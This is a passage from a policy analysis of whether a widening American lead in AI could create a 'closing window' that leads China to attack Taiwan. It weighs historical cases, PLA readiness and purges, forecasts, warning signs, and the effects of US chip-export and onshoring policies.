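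| Taiwanese politics | A growing Taiwanese identity; the DPP's victory in 2024 | The island is drifting away from China | Voters could replace the DPP in January 2028 |
| Population | Fewer people of fighting age | The PLA will have fewer recruits | Moore himself says this may matter little for the next few years |

The indicators are not independent. For example, China's lead in hypersonic missiles and American efforts to end it are one trend. Ten of the 11 form five pairs like this, so Moore's count of 11 to 2 becomes 6 to 2 when each trend counts once.

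Moore also weights each indicator equally in his count. The PLA's preparedness is one of 13, but if a landing would probably fail, the other 12 can hardly make it a good idea. Moore answers that Xi could overestimate his chances, because he has purged senior officers and those who remain may be afraid to give him bad news. This is a serious danger, but it could lead to an attack in any year and does not show that a window is closing.

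Some of the indicators can support either haste or patience. Moore counts China's weak economy as a reason to wait, though he allows that it could tempt Xi to gamble. McKinney and Harris count slowing growth as a reason for haste, and so does Beckley. Because relations with Washington are poor, China may have less to lose by attacking now, but that is a reason to hurry only if Xi expects relations to improve. Moore saw few signs that they would.

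The list also has no indicator for the number of soldiers China would lose, the risk of nuclear war or the difficulty of governing Taiwan afterwards. Moore's method compares attacking now with attacking later but, unlike the worked example, doesn't assess whether attacking at either time would be worthwhile.

### Reasons to wait, and the chance Trump may offer

Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, bases his case for Chinese patience on what he sees in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, where he grew up. The government is leading a building boom there that includes railways, industrial parks, logistics hubs and a new airport three kilometres from Kinmen, an island that Taiwan controls. Beijing also pays companies in Fujian to recruit young Taiwanese. Liu thinks a government that expected war soon would concentrate on mobilising and protecting the coast.

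The construction is suggestive but weak evidence of Xi's intentions. Local officials would probably keep building whether or not he had a secret plan, and an army could use the railways and the airport. Liu argues more convincingly that Beijing has reason to think its present policy is working. Besides holding back arms for Taiwan, the Trump administration reportedly declined in 2025 to approve a stop in New York by Taiwan's president. American support may weaken further and Taiwan may elect a friendlier government, so China can hope to get more by waiting than by fighting.

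Yun Sun, an expert on Chinese foreign policy, draws a less comforting conclusion from similar facts in *A Perfect Storm for Taiwan in 2026?* (2026). She writes that Chinese policy circles became much more confident in 2025 that unification would happen, because they concluded that Trump had little interest in defending Taiwan and saw President Lai losing popularity. China therefore "sees an opportunity that may not arise again", and it could act soon if Taiwan provoked it. But she finds it hard to imagine an attack in 2027, because the party wants stability in a congress year. This contradicts Moore, who thinks Xi would want to take Taiwan before the congress to strengthen his claim to a fourth term.

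The closing window Sun describes comes from American weakness. If Beijing expects the United States to keep losing interest in Taiwan, it should wait. If it thinks Trump is an exception and his successor will be tougher, its best chance ends in January 2029. The AI argument is instead that Beijing should hurry because the United States will become too strong. The two reasons could reinforce each other, since a Chinese leader might believe that Trump would not fight but that his successor would, and with much better AI.

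China also has a middle course between waiting and invading. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution expects an "all-domain pressure campaign" that would slowly strangle Taiwan. Defense Priorities' *How China Will Squeeze, Not Seize Taiwan* also predicts pressure rather than conquest. Gradual pressure would suit a government that wants Taiwan but sees no deadline, because it could increase or ease the pressure as events required. But it would be a poor way to stop American AI, since Taiwan's chip factories could keep exporting for years while the campaign took effect. If China keeps choosing gradual pressure, this is some evidence that its leaders do not expect to lose an AI race soon.

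### What it would cost to take and hold the island

McKinney considers an invasion likely but thinks it would be extremely hard. The United States planned to invade Taiwan in 1944, when Japan had 98,000 soldiers there. American planners wanted three attackers for each defender, or nearly 300,000 men, and they gave up the operation because it would have taken too many resources. Taiwan has 169,000 soldiers today, so the same ratio would require about half a million Chinese troops. If Taiwan could also turn its 1.5 million reservists into effective soldiers, the PLA would need about five million troops, which is more than it has.

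The economic damage would also be enormous. ChinaTalk puts the cost of a blockade alone at $5 trillion, though other countries would bear part of it.

Victory would bring further problems. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) describes an August 2024 paper by scholars at a think tank in Xiamen, Fujian. The scholars urged Beijing to set up a shadow government for Taiwan immediately, but conceded that opposition to unification had deepened on the island. They thought China's system for Hong Kong would not suit Taiwan, and that many Chinese officials lacked a basic understanding of Taiwanese society. Their paper soon disappeared from the Chinese internet.

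Blanchette and McGregor think Beijing would be willing to use repression on a huge scale in Taiwan, but that it would suffer serious political and economic harm for decades as a result. According to a poll they cite, about 1.3 million Taiwanese adults want an immediate declaration of independence, and under Chinese rule they would risk prison. About 6.5 million people support the DPP, which Beijing regards as a source of separatism. By comparison, the Chinese authorities put as many as one million people in prisons and camps in Xinjiang from 2017.

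These costs do not clearly favour waiting over acting soon. If Taiwanese opinion keeps moving away from China, the island will be harder to govern in 2040 than in 2027, so a leader determined to take it would do better to act early. For an undecided leader, high and rising costs are a reason never to invade. How far the costs restrain Xi therefore depends on whether he sees force as one option among several or as something China will eventually have to use.

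### What made China fight in the past

It is hard to tell from Xi's public statements how much time he thinks he has, but China has gone to war often enough to provide a test. The political scientist Thomas Christensen studied China's decisions to use force in *Windows and War*. He concluded, according to Brands and Beckley's *What Will Drive China to War?*, that the party fights when it sees a threat emerging to its territory or the surrounding area, or when it is losing its chance to consolidate control over disputed land. This supports Brands and Beckley's view that China is more dangerous when worried than when confident.

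*Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2007) tests a related theory on all 23 of China's territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005. China used force 16 times, in only six of the disputes, and offered concessions in 17 of them. It seized less than 3% of the land it claimed. Fravel defines a state's bargaining power in a dispute by how much of the disputed land it holds and how well its forces can reach the rest. China usually fought when an opponent was gaining on one of these measures, and left much weaker neighbours alone.

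Fravel also considers whether China attacks when its rivals are distracted. Small Wars Journal warned in July 2026 that a peaking China might strike while the United States was "bogged down elsewhere". But Fravel finds that China did not become more aggressive over Taiwan during the Iraq war. And when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards in 1969, Soviet forces in the area were growing stronger.

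He concedes that his theory does not explain China's attacks on Vietnamese hilltops in the 1980s, which were part of a wider rivalry with Vietnam and the Soviet Union. It also does not fully explain why Mao shelled Taiwanese-held islands in August 1958. Mao's wish to rally the public behind his economic programme helps explain the timing.

In a separate study, Fravel found that China's leaders were more likely to compromise over territory when they faced serious trouble at home. That counts against the idea that an economic slowdown would make Beijing act aggressively abroad. But most of those compromises concerned remote borderlands, which matter much less to the party than Taiwan.

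### Korea in 1950 and India in 1962

The Korean War shows how much risk China has accepted to keep a threat away from its border. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the United States defended the South. President Truman also sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, which led China to postpone its planned assault on Taiwan. By October, American-led forces had defeated the North Korean army and were advancing towards China. Beijing warned through India's ambassador that it would enter the war if American troops crossed into the North.

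On 12 October the Central Intelligence Agency called full-scale Chinese intervention "a continuing possibility" but judged it unlikely, in a memo that The Wilson Quarterly (2020) quotes. Chinese troops crossed the Yalu, the border river, a week later. The PRC was barely a year old and was going to war with a nuclear-armed country without nuclear weapons of its own.

Mao reasoned in a telegram to Premier Zhou Enlai on 13 October that if the enemy reached the Yalu, it would tie down China's army in the north-east and control the electricity supply of the region's south. This fits well with Powell's model of a state that would rather fight once than guard against a threat indefinitely. But the danger Mao saw was an army approaching his border, which he could stop by fighting it.

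The war with India grew out of a competition for empty land in the Himalayas. China expanded first. By late 1961, Indian intelligence reported that China had set up as many as 21 new posts in the western part of the disputed area. India then began what it called the forward policy, building 36 posts in the west in the spring and summer of 1962, some behind Chinese positions. It built another 34 in the east.

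China tried to block the Indian posts and proposed talks, but India refused to negotiate without preconditions. By late August Chinese leaders had decided that only force would stop India. Chinese troops attacked along the disputed border on 20 October and launched a second offensive in November, and then China announced that it would withdraw. It gained at most about 1,000 square kilometres. According to a Chinese diplomat, Mao hoped the attack would "create ten years of stability on the border".

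At the time, Mao's economic policies had caused a famine, there was unrest in Xinjiang, and Taiwan's ruler, Chiang Kai-shek, was preparing to invade the mainland. Chinese leaders thought their enemies were taking advantage of these problems. Fravel concludes that pressure elsewhere made China's decline on the Indian border seem worse.

### When China held back

Beijing did not attack Taiwan in 1962, although it took Chiang's threat seriously. In June it ordered five coastal provinces to prepare and moved five divisions to the area. Then the American ambassador in Warsaw told his Chinese counterpart that Washington had no intention of supporting an attack on the mainland, and the crisis passed. Four months later the same leaders, in the same difficult year, went to war with India. In Fravel's explanation, the American assurance removed the threat from Taiwan, while India kept adding posts.

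China also refrained from using force in 1999. On 9 July, Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described relations with China in a German interview as "a special state-to-state relationship", which Beijing regarded as a step towards independence. China's military newspaper replied that the country would not "sit by and watch". Within days the State Department repeated that the United States had a one-China policy, and President Clinton then called China's president, Jiang Zemin, to tell him the same. By the end of the month American envoys had gone to both Beijing and Taipei.

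In 1995, by contrast, Washington gave Lee a visa after assuring Beijing that it would not. China responded with military exercises and missile tests, which by March 1996 had effectively blockaded Taiwan's two main ports. In both cases Beijing seems to have cared most about whether the United States was helping Taiwan move towards independence.

The assurances worked partly because Washington could keep them by declining to support a specific act, such as Chiang's invasion or Lee's statement. A promise never to use better AI against China would be much less specific, so the commitment problem would be harder to overcome.

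### What the record implies for a fear about AI

In Fravel's cases, China usually reacted to events in or around the disputed place, such as a new military post or an American treaty with Taiwan. New technology mattered when it came close to the disputed place. In March 1957, Chinese leaders learned that the United States planned to base nuclear-tipped Matador missiles on Taiwan, and this contributed to the worries that led to the 1958 crisis. American drones or missiles using advanced AI might provoke a similar reaction if Washington stationed them on the island. A better AI model in a California data centre is much less like anything that has led China to fight.

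The nearest precedent for a general American lead in technology is the atomic bomb. The United States had it and China did not from 1949 until China's first test in 1964. During those years American officials threatened China with nuclear weapons more than once. Mao fought and provoked crises in this period, but he responded to the bomb itself by building his own. The comparison is imperfect because China could not stop the American nuclear programme by attacking a neighbour, whereas an attack on Taiwan would cut off most of the chips for American AI. Still, it is an example of China responding to a frightening technological gap by trying to close it.

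China's past behaviour also makes a limited use of force more likely than an invasion to stop American AI. In the three main Taiwan Strait crises, China shelled or seized small islands or fired missiles near Taiwan, mostly to show resolve and discourage American support for Taiwan. Similar action today would probably interrupt chip shipments too briefly to matter much to American AI.

Fear of AI could still make such a crisis more dangerous. In 1962 Chinese leaders saw the Indian posts, the unrest in Xinjiang and Chiang's preparations as connected, and this made them readier to fight India. If today's leaders believed the United States was about to pull far ahead in AI, they might see an arms sale or a Taiwanese election as part of a larger American plan and react more strongly than they otherwise would.

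AI may matter more directly in Christensen's theory than in Fravel's. Fravel notes that his version concerns China's bargaining power in a particular dispute, not its overall position in the world, which a lasting American lead in AI would damage most. But in Brands and Beckley's summary, Christensen too ties China's wars to its territory, its immediate surroundings and disputed land. AI would fit that pattern only if Chinese leaders expected to lose Taiwan because of it, for instance because it made the island impossible to invade or emboldened Washington to recognise Taiwan's independence.

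## Checking readiness and reading the warning signs

If China's leaders thought they were running out of time on Taiwan, they would probably speed up their military preparations and start getting the public ready for war. Neither was obvious by December 2026. Xi had removed most of his top commanders and was still talking about peaceful unification, and Chinese aircraft had flown near Taiwan much less often than in 2025. But each of these facts has more than one explanation, and a leader planning a surprise attack would try to look calm.

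### What American officials expect

The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, released on 23 December 2025, deals mainly with capability. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) says the Pentagon concluded that purges and corruption investigations were causing short-term disruption, but that the PLA was still making progress towards its 2027 goal. The Pentagon also believed China was refining options to take Taiwan by "brute force" (Army Times, 2026).

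In March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not currently intend to invade Taiwan in 2027. They repeated their earlier view that the PLA's progress was "steady but uneven". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) also quotes their assessment that Chinese officials recognise a landing would be "extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure". In the worked example, this means that Beijing's own estimate of q(now) is low. A leader who thought so would attack soon only if he expected a very large loss from American AI and believed that a war would avert much of it.

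The Washington Times (2026) complained that the agencies had "minimized the threat from China". In December, The Washington Times (2025) had reported that the Pentagon was toning down its language on China while Trump sought a trade deal. Politics may have softened the agencies' wording in March too, although they had previously called the PLA's progress uneven.

By autumn, Reuters's sources thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). The sources were two serving officials, one former official and a person familiar with the matter. They said this was partly because Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's next election, and partly because Xi's anti-corruption campaign has delayed the PLA, which probably achieved less in 2025 than it had intended. One official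 said "way too many pieces" were still missing for what would be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings.

The same official said China had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion must succeed quickly. If so, the PLA has to be better prepared than it would need to be for a long war, which is another reason to wait. Nobody outside the government can check these claims, and the officials spoke a week after Xi visited Washington, when the administration had reason to play down the danger. But the officials also said that Xi had not withdrawn his instruction to be ready by 2027.

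General Clark's forces in the Pacific are still preparing for 2027. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* describes a US Army programme called Army Ready Forward, under which his forces rotate troops, equipment and supplies through islands closer to China. This makes sense even if an invasion that year is unlikely, because the Army would have no time to catch up if one came.

### What the purges have done to the PLA

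The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, used to have seven members, but only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin are still active. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M’Ba and Ho, 2026) reports that the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers in October 2026. They include Zhang Youxia, a former vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, who had run the joint staff. Several others had held senior posts in the regional commands and the services. CSIS data show that the purges since 2022 are "far more extensive than previously understood".

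These men would have planned and led an invasion, and Morris and colleagues think the PLA has lost a lot of operational experience. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, doubt that it is replacing them with equally good officers, because Xi may be putting political loyalty first. They interviewed military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, India and other countries who have dealt with the PLA directly, and they found several other weaknesses:

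- Military commanders share authority with political commissars, which could cause confusion and delay in battle.
- The PLA may struggle to find and hit targets that it has not planned for in advance.
- It is bad at detecting submarines.
- Corruption may have left it with defective weapons and false records of training and maintenance.

Mobile missile launchers and submarines would be among the main threats to a Chinese landing fleet, so slow targeting and poor submarine detection would hurt China in a war over Taiwan. China is working on both weaknesses, and better AI might help with targeting in particular, which gives Beijing a reason to wait. Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses because they think most studies of the PLA dwell on its strengths. They still call China a formidable opponent that has improved in almost every area.

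The purges are also some evidence about Xi's intentions. He probably thinks he has time, because a leader who expected to order an invasion within a year or two would be unlikely to break up the team that had to run it. However, he may have removed some officers because they had lied to him about how ready the PLA was, in which case the purges would be part of preparing for a war. He may also have removed some because they told him it was not ready and he did not want to hear it, which would leave fewer people who might talk him out of a war.

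Most specialists do not think the purges rule out an attack. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) surveyed 79 former American officials and China experts in December 2025 for *Surveying the Experts*. Only 13% thought the purges had damaged readiness enough to prevent China from using significant force in the next two years. About 57% thought the effect was major but would not prevent China from doing so. The survey came before Zhang Youxia's fall, so the same experts might now be a little more doubtful about the PLA.

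On 29 October 2026, China's defence ministry announced a reorganisation of military education that includes colleges for unmanned and intelligent engineering. Students who enter them now will not reach their units for several years. This fits a long build-up better than a rush to war, but it is weak evidence because any large military trains people for the next decade regardless of its near-term plans.

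### Ships for a landing

An invasion of Taiwan would require ships that can land troops and vehicles, and China keeps adding them. The amphibious assault ship Sichuan completed its first sea trial in November 2025, according to the Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch* (2025). The Sichuan would help in an invasion, but China could also use it in the South China Sea or to impress its neighbours.

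The PLA would also need civilian ferries, and it has practised loading military vehicles onto them. China has built barges that link up to form a temporary pier, so heavy vehicles can land where there is no port. The barges are stronger evidence of Beijing's aims than the Sichuan is, because they have few other military uses. They show that Beijing wants to be able to invade Taiwan, but a government with no date in mind would build them too.

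Outsiders could learn more about timing from ferries. These normally carry passengers and trucks, so the PLA could not take large numbers of them out of service without disrupting coastal transport. Commercial ship-tracking would probably reveal a large withdrawal within days. The PLA might only be using the ferries for an exercise, so how many it took and how long it kept them would matter more than whether it had taken any.

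Jones and colleagues also write that limited sealift constrains China's ability to fight beyond the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. That shortage would matter less in the Taiwan Strait than in a war farther out in the Pacific.

### What Chinese forces did around Taiwan in 2026

In the last days of December 2025, the PLA held a large exercise around Taiwan. The PLA said its bombers simulated precision strikes on targets in Taiwan, and ships led by an amphibious assault ship practised landing rapidly and seizing ports. Long-range launchers fired 27 rockets, according to The Washington Times. The United States had announced its $11 billion arms package for Taiwan earlier that month, so the exercise may have been a protest as well as a rehearsal.

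Chinese military flights near Taiwan then fell by about half, from 3,603 between 1 January and 19 August 2025 to 1,763 in the same period of 2026, according to Ho and Morris's (2026) comparison of Taiwanese defence ministry reports. Days without any aircraft rose from 12 to 43, and days with more than 50 flights fell from eight to none. In both years, about 71% of the flights crossed the median line of the Strait or entered Taiwan's air defence zone, so the PLA was flying less often, and its flights were no more aggressive than before.

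Over the same months, Taiwan's military detected Chinese government ships 457 times, up from 183, and most of the increase came from China's coast guard. Since June these ships have patrolled east of Taiwan's main island, and some have hailed foreign merchant ships. In July the coast guard described its presence there as "normalized law-enforcement patrols".

The eastern patrols matter more than one would expect from the number of ships, because supplies and reinforcements from the Pacific would reach Taiwan through those waters. China could be practising for a blockade, but the patrols began after Japan and the Philippines announced talks on their sea boundaries. Ho and Morris think Beijing is trying to establish legal authority over the area by making its presence seem ordinary, and that kind of pressure takes years to produce results.

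The pace picked up again in autumn. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, counted 294 flights in November, the most in any month of 2026, though 27% fewer than in November 2025. Taiwan detected 49 aircraft on 2 November, the highest daily total of the year. The carrier Liaoning meanwhile sailed around the Philippines with its escorts, and Taiwan's defence minister said it had practised keeping other forces out of the western Pacific.

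Morris and colleagues describe these deployments as part of one of the PLA's largest exercises in the region. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks the surge was more likely several operations that happened to overlap. The disagreement matters because an invasion would require air, naval and ground forces to work to a single plan, and Jones and colleagues consider such coordination one of the PLA's weak points. If Yang is right, China showed that it can operate many ships and aircraft at once, but it did not rehearse a campaign. Analysts quoted in CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) similarly saw a burst of Chinese activity in July as an effort to make a wider range of operations routine.

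Beijing also seems to adjust its flights for political reasons. It sent an average of only four aircraft a day in the week of November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The only day that month without aircraft was 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. Chinese leaders may have wanted to avoid frightening voters into supporting the DPP. If so, they still think Taiwanese politics might go their way.

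None of these counts measures intention directly. The drop in flights could be a result of the purges, a favour to Trump or an attempt to make Taiwan less watchful. The trend also depends on what is counted. The official who spoke to Reuters called the PLA's 2025 exercises smaller and less threatening than in previous years, while Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* that overall activity rose. Both could be right if China held milder set-piece exercises but ran more routine patrols.

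### What Xi has said about Taiwan

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their public remarks give little sign of a deadline. After the September meeting, Trump said only that Taiwan had come up and that Xi understood his position. In a speech the following week, Xi spoke of promoting the peaceful development of cross-Strait relations to achieve "reunification".

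Trump also said in 2025 that Xi had told him China would not invade while Trump was president. If Xi meant this, he was prepared to wait until January 2029, which would be strange for someone who thought American AI was about to make Taiwan impossible to take. But Trump is the only source for the promise, and Xi gave up nothing by making it. It may have encouraged Trump to delay arms sales, which would benefit Beijing whether or not Xi intended to keep his word.

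Xi's statements to Chinese officials are better evidence than his statements to Trump, since the officials have to act on them. He might prepare them for war by dropping the word "peaceful", or by declaring that the possibilities for peaceful reunification were "completely exhausted", which is one of the legal conditions for using force. The September speech did neither. China's foreign ministry responded to the March estimate from American intelligence by saying that Taiwan was an internal affair, according to AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026).

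Chinese foreign-policy writers have been less restrained. *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (2026) mentions a debate in Chinese journals in February and March 2026 about whether the present geopolitical moment was the "best" one, which is the closest thing to open talk of a window. The debate seems to concern ordinary geopolitics, since the paper mentions it just after describing Washington's delay over arms and Taiwan's loss of diplomatic partners. In a survey by Lin and colleagues, about 68% of experts agreed that China saw the United States as less committed to defending Taiwan than a year earlier.

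Other Chinese specialists worry about the United States and Japan. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, surveyed dozens of senior experts about external risks to China in 2026. Its summary begins with the unpredictability of American politics and the hard line of Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who had suggested that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival.

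### How the 2028 elections could trigger a crisis

Reuters's sources expect the danger to grow if the DPP wins Taiwan's presidency again in January 2028, especially if President Lai is re-elected. One official said 2028 would then become "pretty sporty". In the local elections of November 2026, the first real test of opinion, the DPP made large gains but failed to defeat KMT incumbents in key cities (Ha, 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*).

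Those results make a friendlier government less likely than Beijing may have hoped, but local elections are a poor guide to presidential ones. The DPP did badly in the local elections of 2022 and won the presidency a little over a year later. Chinese leaders therefore still have reason to wait for the presidential vote and to avoid doing anything that would help Lai before then.

China could respond to a DPP victory with sanctions, a short blockade or missile tests instead of invading, as it has responded to earlier political setbacks. The ten weeks between the American election in November 2028 and the inauguration could be especially tense if Chinese leaders conclude that the next president will be tougher than Trump.

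### What forecasters expect

Surveys and forecasting platforms mostly put the chance of an early invasion low and the chance of trouble after 2027 higher. These estimates depend on the exact question, since some questions cover only an invasion while others include a blockade.

- Lin and colleagues asked their 79 experts in December 2025 about the risk of a US-China military conflict over Taiwan over the next three years, compared with one year earlier. About 41% said it was higher, 24% lower and 35% unchanged.
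- Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, asked 51 experts about the likelihood of "a Chinese military invasion of Taiwan in the next five years". They largely agreed that it was unlikely.
- In December 2025, participants in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) put a 1% chance on the PLA deciding to "invade, blockade, or attack the main island of Taiwan" by 1 June 2026. It did not.
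- On the forecasting site Metaculus, casens (2022), in *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan*, asked forecasters by what year an invasion would happen. In about October 2025 they put the chance of one before 2028 at 12%.
- A related Metaculus question asks, "Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?" In about November 2025, the forecast was 40% for 2030 and 70% for 2035.
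- Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a market that uses play money, stood at 32% on an unknown date no earlier than May 2025. It settles according to the Metaculus invasion question.

Combining the last forecast with the Metaculus figure for 2028 gives a rough picture of the timing. A 12% chance by the end of 2027 is about 6% a year. To reach 32% by the end of 2029, the risk in 2028 and 2029 would have to be about 12% a year, twice as high. The two figures come from different groups and probably from different times, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the view of the officials who expect more danger after Taiwan votes.

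All these forecasts cover an attack for any reason. If the chance of an invasion before 2028 is 12%, the chance of one caused by American AI must be smaller, and probably much smaller, given how little evidence there is that Beijing links the two. The forecasts with known dates are about a year old, so they predate the biggest changes in American AI, the November 2026 controls, and the latest expulsions from the PLA.

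### Signs that would point to AI

Many warnings of war would look the same whatever the motive. A government about to attack might call up reservists, collect extra blood for hospitals, take ferries off their routes and move its money beyond the reach of American sanctions, whether it was worried about AI, Taiwanese voters or new American missiles. The signs in the table would be better evidence of the motive, though none would be conclusive.

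| Sign | Why it would suggest an AI motive | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A party text calls the American lead in AI irreversible or a threat to party rule | Xi's published speeches treat technological gaps as something China can close | Leaders exaggerate dangers to make officials work harder on chips |
| PLA authors argue that American AI makes an early Taiwan campaign necessary | This is the closing-window argument itself | An ambitious officer may want a bigger budget for military AI |
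| Cyberattacks or drills concentrate on TSMC's packaging plants and Taiwan's air cargo | Stopping either would cut off AI chips but would do less to help China take the island | Spies want TSMC's technology, and any blockade has to stop aircraft |
| China hoards AI chips, memory and spare parts for chipmaking tools | It may expect a war to end foreign supplies | Companies fear further export controls |
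| Beijing offers restraint over Taiwan in return for limits on American AI or more chips | It would be willing to trade one concern for the other | Negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get |
| The PLA prepares to attack before January 2028 although the KMT looks likely to win | The older political motives favour waiting for the vote | Xi may want to act while Trump is president, or may be answering a provocation |

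How much a sign should change an analyst's mind depends on how likely it would be to appear anyway. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that Xi privately fears a closing window because of AI. China might be 80% likely to hoard chips if he has this fear and 60% likely if he doesn't, since the export controls are reason enough to hoard them. Seeing the hoarding would then raise the probability that he has the fear from 20% to only 25%. Now suppose a party text openly arguing that AI is closing the window had a 10% chance of appearing if he has the fear and a 1% chance if he doesn't. Finding one would raise the probability from 20% to about 71%.

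No party text calling the American lead irreversible had surfaced by December 2026. Beijing's rejection of Nvidia's H200 is also slight evidence against the idea that it is hoarding for a war. The last sign will become more useful during 2027, as polls for the presidential election appear and the PLA's preparations for 2028 can be seen.

### Common mistakes

The most familiar error is to treat readiness as intent, but it is just as risky to assume that China won't attack because the PLA isn't ready. The PLA's troubles make an invasion less attractive, but Xi may not know how bad they are, and he may decide that a political emergency leaves him no choice. Evidence that the PLA is not ready should therefore lower an analyst's estimate of the chance of a planned attack more than that of a desperate one.

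Beijing's silence is also easy to misuse as evidence, because Chinese leaders would probably say nothing about a closing window whether or not they saw one. People on either side of the question could test their views by writing down what they expect to see by a certain date, such as a change in Xi's language at the 2027 party congress, and then checking whether it happened.

Analysts in Washington often assume that Chinese leaders share their view of AGI. They may then see a new American model as a turning point, look for a Chinese military response, and find one, because the PLA is active near Taiwan nearly all the time. In November 2026 it carried out joint combat patrols on the 4th, 12th, 21st and 27th, so an AI announcement on any day that month would have fallen within four days of a patrol and might have seemed to provoke it. A better test would be whether Chinese activity changes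 more after AI announcements than at other times, after accounting for arms sales, elections and summits.

Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Dozens of articles about Chinese intentions trace back to the March intelligence assessment or to the four people who spoke to Reuters, and most counts of Chinese aircraft come from the same daily reports by Taiwan's defence ministry. If the intelligence agencies have misjudged Xi, the articles that quote them are wrong in the same way.

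## Judging which American policies raise or lower the risk

In the worked example, Beijing attacks now if q(now)V − C + rL exceeds both zero and q(later)V − C. American policy can do little about V, the value Beijing places on Taiwan, but it can affect an attack's chance of success (q), the cost of the war (C), the loss Beijing expects from American AI (L), and the share of that loss an attack would avert (r). Most policies under discussion change several of these at once, often in opposite directions.

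### Tightening export controls to extend the American lead

In *2028*, published in May 2026, the AI company Anthropic made one of the fullest recent arguments for tighter controls. It argues that Chinese developers have the talent, energy and data to compete but too little computing power, and that they have kept up by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and distilling American models. If Washington stopped all this, the United States might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

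Anthropic fears that advanced AI would let the Communist Party automate repression and strengthen the PLA. It also thinks a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety precautions, and that talks with Beijing about AI safety would go better if the United States were far ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policies it recommends, though that does not make its arguments wrong. Washington adopted part of what Anthropic recommends in November 2026, when it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips.

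The paper does not address whether a longer lead could make an attack on Taiwan more likely. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be about two to three times the recent average, so it would probably raise L. Tighter controls would also raise r, because China would have less foreign computing power to lose in a war.

The earlier example of a two-year cut-off in chip supply gives a rough idea of the combined effect. A complete cut-off removed 0.8 doublings of the American advantage in computing power if China could otherwise buy and rent foreign chips, and 2 doublings if it could not. If each doubling matters about equally to Beijing, strict controls more than double rL, the benefit to China of slowing American AI by force.

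Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". It might be once the United States had it, but a lead that arrives in 2028 would reduce q(later) before it had much effect on q(now), which would create a closing window. Anthropic also believes that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". The slow delivery of American drones suggests otherwise, except perhaps for cyber operations. If Anthropic is right about the speed, the shift in power would be sudden, which is the most dangerous kind in Powell's model.

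### Loosening controls to give China a stake in Taiwan's chips

The case for loosening controls starts from the silicon shield. If Chinese companies could again order their best chips from TSMC, or freely buy Nvidia chips made there, a war would cut off their supply as well as their American rivals'. C would rise and r would fall. L would also fall, because Chinese AI would be closer to American AI. Fearon sees this kind of concession as a way out of a commitment problem.

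This plan's main weakness is that Beijing may not want the dependence, as its rejection of the H200 suggests. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Removing the controls might not reverse that, because Chinese leaders have seen how quickly Washington can impose them.

Better access to chips could also help the PLA. Anthropic says the PLA already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chips alone are unlikely to raise q(now) by much in the next few years, but any help to the PLA is a real drawback of loosening controls.

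The worst policy for Taiwan may be to let China become dependent on foreign chips and then cut off the supply, as the United States did with Japan's oil in 1941. Stable rules, whether strict or loose, would give Beijing fewer reasons to suddenly revise its estimate of L.

### Moving chip production to the United States

New American fabs and packaging plants will eventually reduce r, but TSMC is still building most of them. Beijing can follow their progress and work out when an attack would lose much of its effect on American AI.

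In the third case of the worked example, with an L of 40 and a 0.5 chance of success, attacking was worth −10 + 40r. If r is 0.4 today and new American plants will reduce it to 0.2 by 2030, an attack now is worth 6, but the same attack in 2030 is worth −2. Beijing would therefore attack now or not at all. The new plants eventually remove the AI motive for war, but until they open, they give China a deadline for attacking.

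Leaving the factories in Taiwan would keep r high indefinitely, so this is a reason to move them quickly, starting with packaging, rather than to keep them there. It also counts against exaggerating the speed of the move, as Trump has done, because that makes the deadline look closer than it is.

The move could also raise q(later) by making the United States less willing to fight for Taiwan. Suppose q(later) rose to 0.7 in the same example. An attack in 2030 would then be worth 18, with 10 from the ordinary motives and 8 from slowing American AI. Beijing would wait, but only because it expected an easier war later. To avoid creating that expectation, Washington would have to convince Beijing that American interest in Taiwan does not depend on semiconductors, and Trump's description of arms sales as a negotiating chip makes that harder.

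### Promising restraint

The United States could try to reduce L without giving up its lead, by convincing Beijing that it would not use better AI to destroy or subjugate China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. The paper defines "trampling" as using AI to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as not trampling rivals even with AI that would make it easy.

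Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial if AI made the country far richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that intentions can change. A later president may be more aggressive, or the present leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

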